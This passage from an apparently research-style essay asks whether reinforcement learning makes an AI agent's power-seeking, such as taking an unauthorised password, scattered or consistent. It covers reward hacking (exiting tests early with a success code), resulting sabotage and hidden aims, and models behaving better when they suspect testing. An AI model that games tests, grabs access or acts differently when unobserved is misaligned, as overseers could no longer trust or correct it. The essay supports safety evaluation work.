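| 10 | 54% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 20 | 99% | 2% | 0.0006% |

The same training procedure can make a scattered tendency almost universal or almost remove it. A habit that is sometimes rewarded soon becomes common, because each increase gives training more examples to reinforce. Real training is messier, because developers often encourage some variety in a model's actions so that it keeps trying new approaches, and they usually stop long before any behaviour becomes certain. They also train on many kinds of task at once, and training on one can change behaviour on others.

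A lot of real power-seeking may fall in the middle column. If a scoring program checks only whether the final code works, and the password made no difference to the code, training doesn't directly affect the habit.

The model also assumes that T can't tell one situation from another. If some training tasks have an audit that catches the theft and others don't, a capable T could learn to take the password every time in unaudited tasks and never in audited ones. Someone who averaged over all the tasks would still see a tendency that appears in only some runs.

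### Does it help that developers only reduce total error?

Sohl-Dickstein replied to his critics that companies try to reduce total error, not to change how it divides into bias and variance. He agrees that smarter models will act more like optimizers of the outcomes they were trained to achieve. He thinks the open question is what the remaining failures will look like.

The table supports him when the training target is right. If the company gives a low score to every run in which T takes the password, the lapses almost disappear after 20 rounds. The few that remain are as scattered as before, with an error-incoherence above 0.99999. The errors became inconsistent because training removed nearly all of them, not because anyone tried to make them inconsistent.

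When the target rewards the wrong thing, the same pressure has the opposite effect. Suppose the company wants T to keep to its permissions but scores it only on closed repair requests, and the password helps T close more of them. T's error on the score falls with every round. Its error-incoherence relative to what the company wanted drops from 0.98 to about 0.015, because T now takes the password in nearly every run. The company did not deliberately train for this shift from variance to bias. In Hägele and colleagues' terms, the extra bias comes from the gap between the target and what the company intended, which better training can't close.

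Developers can't write a perfect score for a long, open-ended job, and a score based only on results will reward any extra access that improves them. Sohl-Dickstein's reassurance leaves out this case, which may cover much of what people fear.

His critics' argument also has a gap. One of them linked to an article on why models might naturally become optimizers, and he replies that the article doesn't show this happens before they settle on the right goal. That seems correct. Becoming a better optimizer makes a model more dangerous only if it is optimizing for the wrong thing, and reinforcement learning can teach a model both how to optimize and which goal to pursue.

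### From finishing tasks to seeking power

Taking extra access could become a general habit because it helps with many different tasks. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of success on each training task, and administrator access would raise that to 70 percent on one task in ten and make no difference on the others. An agent that always took the access would succeed 52 percent of the time, so training would favour the habit even though it is useless on most tasks. If graders caught the agent and failed it in 1 percent of its runs, its success rate would still be about 51.5 percent. They would need to catch it in about 4 percent of runs to cancel this advantage.

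Long tasks make this worse. The score for a run of 1,000 steps often comes only at the end, and simple training methods then make every step of a successful run more likely, including a needless theft at step 40. Shorter tasks, or graders who look at individual steps, make it easier to tell which actions were useful. Redwood Research expects companies to get more of their models' abilities from reinforcement learning on long tasks, and expects this to make serious misalignment more likely.

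Two things limit this route. As a model becomes more skilled, it could learn which tasks need the access and take it only for those. And training on tasks that end after a few hours gives a model little practice at holding power for months.

Memory can turn a scattered tendency into a consistent one without further training. Suppose many copies of T share a file of notes, and any copy that takes the password writes it down. If each run has a 2 percent chance of this happening, the password is more likely than not to be in the file after 35 runs, and the chance rises to 87 percent after 100. If nine out of ten later copies use any working password they find, a lapse that was rare in single runs becomes routine. Something similar happened in the 2026 breach at Hugging Face, where agents acted on one another's discoveries.

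This route is easier to block than the others because engineers can read and erase the notes or change the password. But shared memory is an obvious way to make agents better at long jobs, so companies have a strong reason to provide it.

### A cheat that spread

Rewarded shortcuts could also change how a model behaves in situations its training never covered. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They started with a model trained only to predict text and told it about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. One trick was to end the test program early with a code that signals success, so the tests never ran. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable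 to such tricks.

The model learned to cheat at programming, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave on unrelated tests, in ways nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to help with the code for their own project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts. When they asked it a simple question about its goals, in about half of its answers its written reasoning involved hiding its real aims. It also cooperated with imaginary criminals.

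This experiment is the strongest evidence that a narrow rewarded shortcut can lead to wider misconduct, including misconduct that resembles scheming. But the misconduct became broader without becoming fully consistent, since the model attempted sabotage in only 12 percent of runs. The researchers also taught the model how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would work, so the experiment shows what can happen when a model learns to cheat, not how often ordinary training produces such a model.

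The researchers first tried to repair the model with standard safety training, in which a model learns from people's preferences between its replies, using prompts that looked like ordinary chat. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so someone who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved. An inconsistent tendency can therefore be what remains of a more general one that training only partly removed.

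More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating. The most surprising remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to add a line to the model's instructions during reinforcement learning that said the cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated in over 99 percent of runs, but the wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent. A plausible explanation is that when a model cheats against its instructions, it learns to be the kind of system that ignores what people want, and that it doesn't learn this when it has permission to cheat. So the effect of rewarding an act on a model's other behaviour seems to depend on what the act means in context, which the simple model of T's odds leaves out.

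### Training that reduces a tendency

Training can also make misconduct rarer outside the situations it covers. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about written rules against covert actions before they acted. Covert actions included secretly withholding information or breaking a rule. Across 26 tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

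The roughly thirtyfold reduction is good evidence that training doesn't always amplify such tendencies. But after the training, the models wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself lowered the rate of covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the models recognizing tests more often. A model could score 0.4 percent because it had lost the tendency or because it now acted on it only when unobserved.

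Both experiments measured misconduct before and after a particular kind of training. Neither followed a deployed model through many rounds of training on long tasks, which would be the closest test of whether commercial pressure makes its power-seeking consistent.

### Telling consistency from competence

A rise in successful power grabs could mean that a model attempts them more often or that it has become better at them. Suppose a model tries to take administrator access without permission in 2 percent of runs and succeeds in a tenth of those attempts, so it gains access in 0.2 percent of runs. A year later, it gains access in 1.6 percent of runs. It may still try in 2 percent of runs but now succeed in 80 percent of attempts, or it may still succeed in a tenth of attempts but try in 16 percent of runs. The tendency has become more frequent only in the second case, and an evaluator who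 counts only successes can't tell the two apart. Evaluators should therefore count failed attempts as well as successful ones, and separately measure how well the model can gain access when asked to.

An overall rate of attempts still doesn't show where they happen. A better method is to run every saved version of the model many times in each of a large, fixed set of situations and see how the rates are distributed. The rate will move towards 100 percent in more and more situations if a tendency is becoming consistent, and will fall almost everywhere if training is removing it. A worrying intermediate result would be a rate that climbs to nearly 100 percent in a few situations while it drops to zero in the rest, since the average could stay at 2 percent throughout.

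Evaluators could also vary how useful a password is for the task. If a model takes passwords mainly when it needs them to finish, better models may take fewer because they can finish without them. If a model still takes passwords often when they are useless, the habit no longer depends on the tasks that once rewarded it. If a model accepts a lower score to get or keep a password, it is seeking access for more than its use in the task. That would be much stronger evidence of a consistent tendency than many opportunistic thefts.

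Continued pursuit of power after a task ends is the behavior that greater competence alone is least able to explain. To test for it, evaluators could end the task, give the agent's copies unrelated work, and revoke the extra access. A more skilful version of T might take the password faster and leave fewer traces, but it would have no reason to go back for it. If separate copies kept trying to regain the same access without sharing notes, training would have produced something much closer to M.
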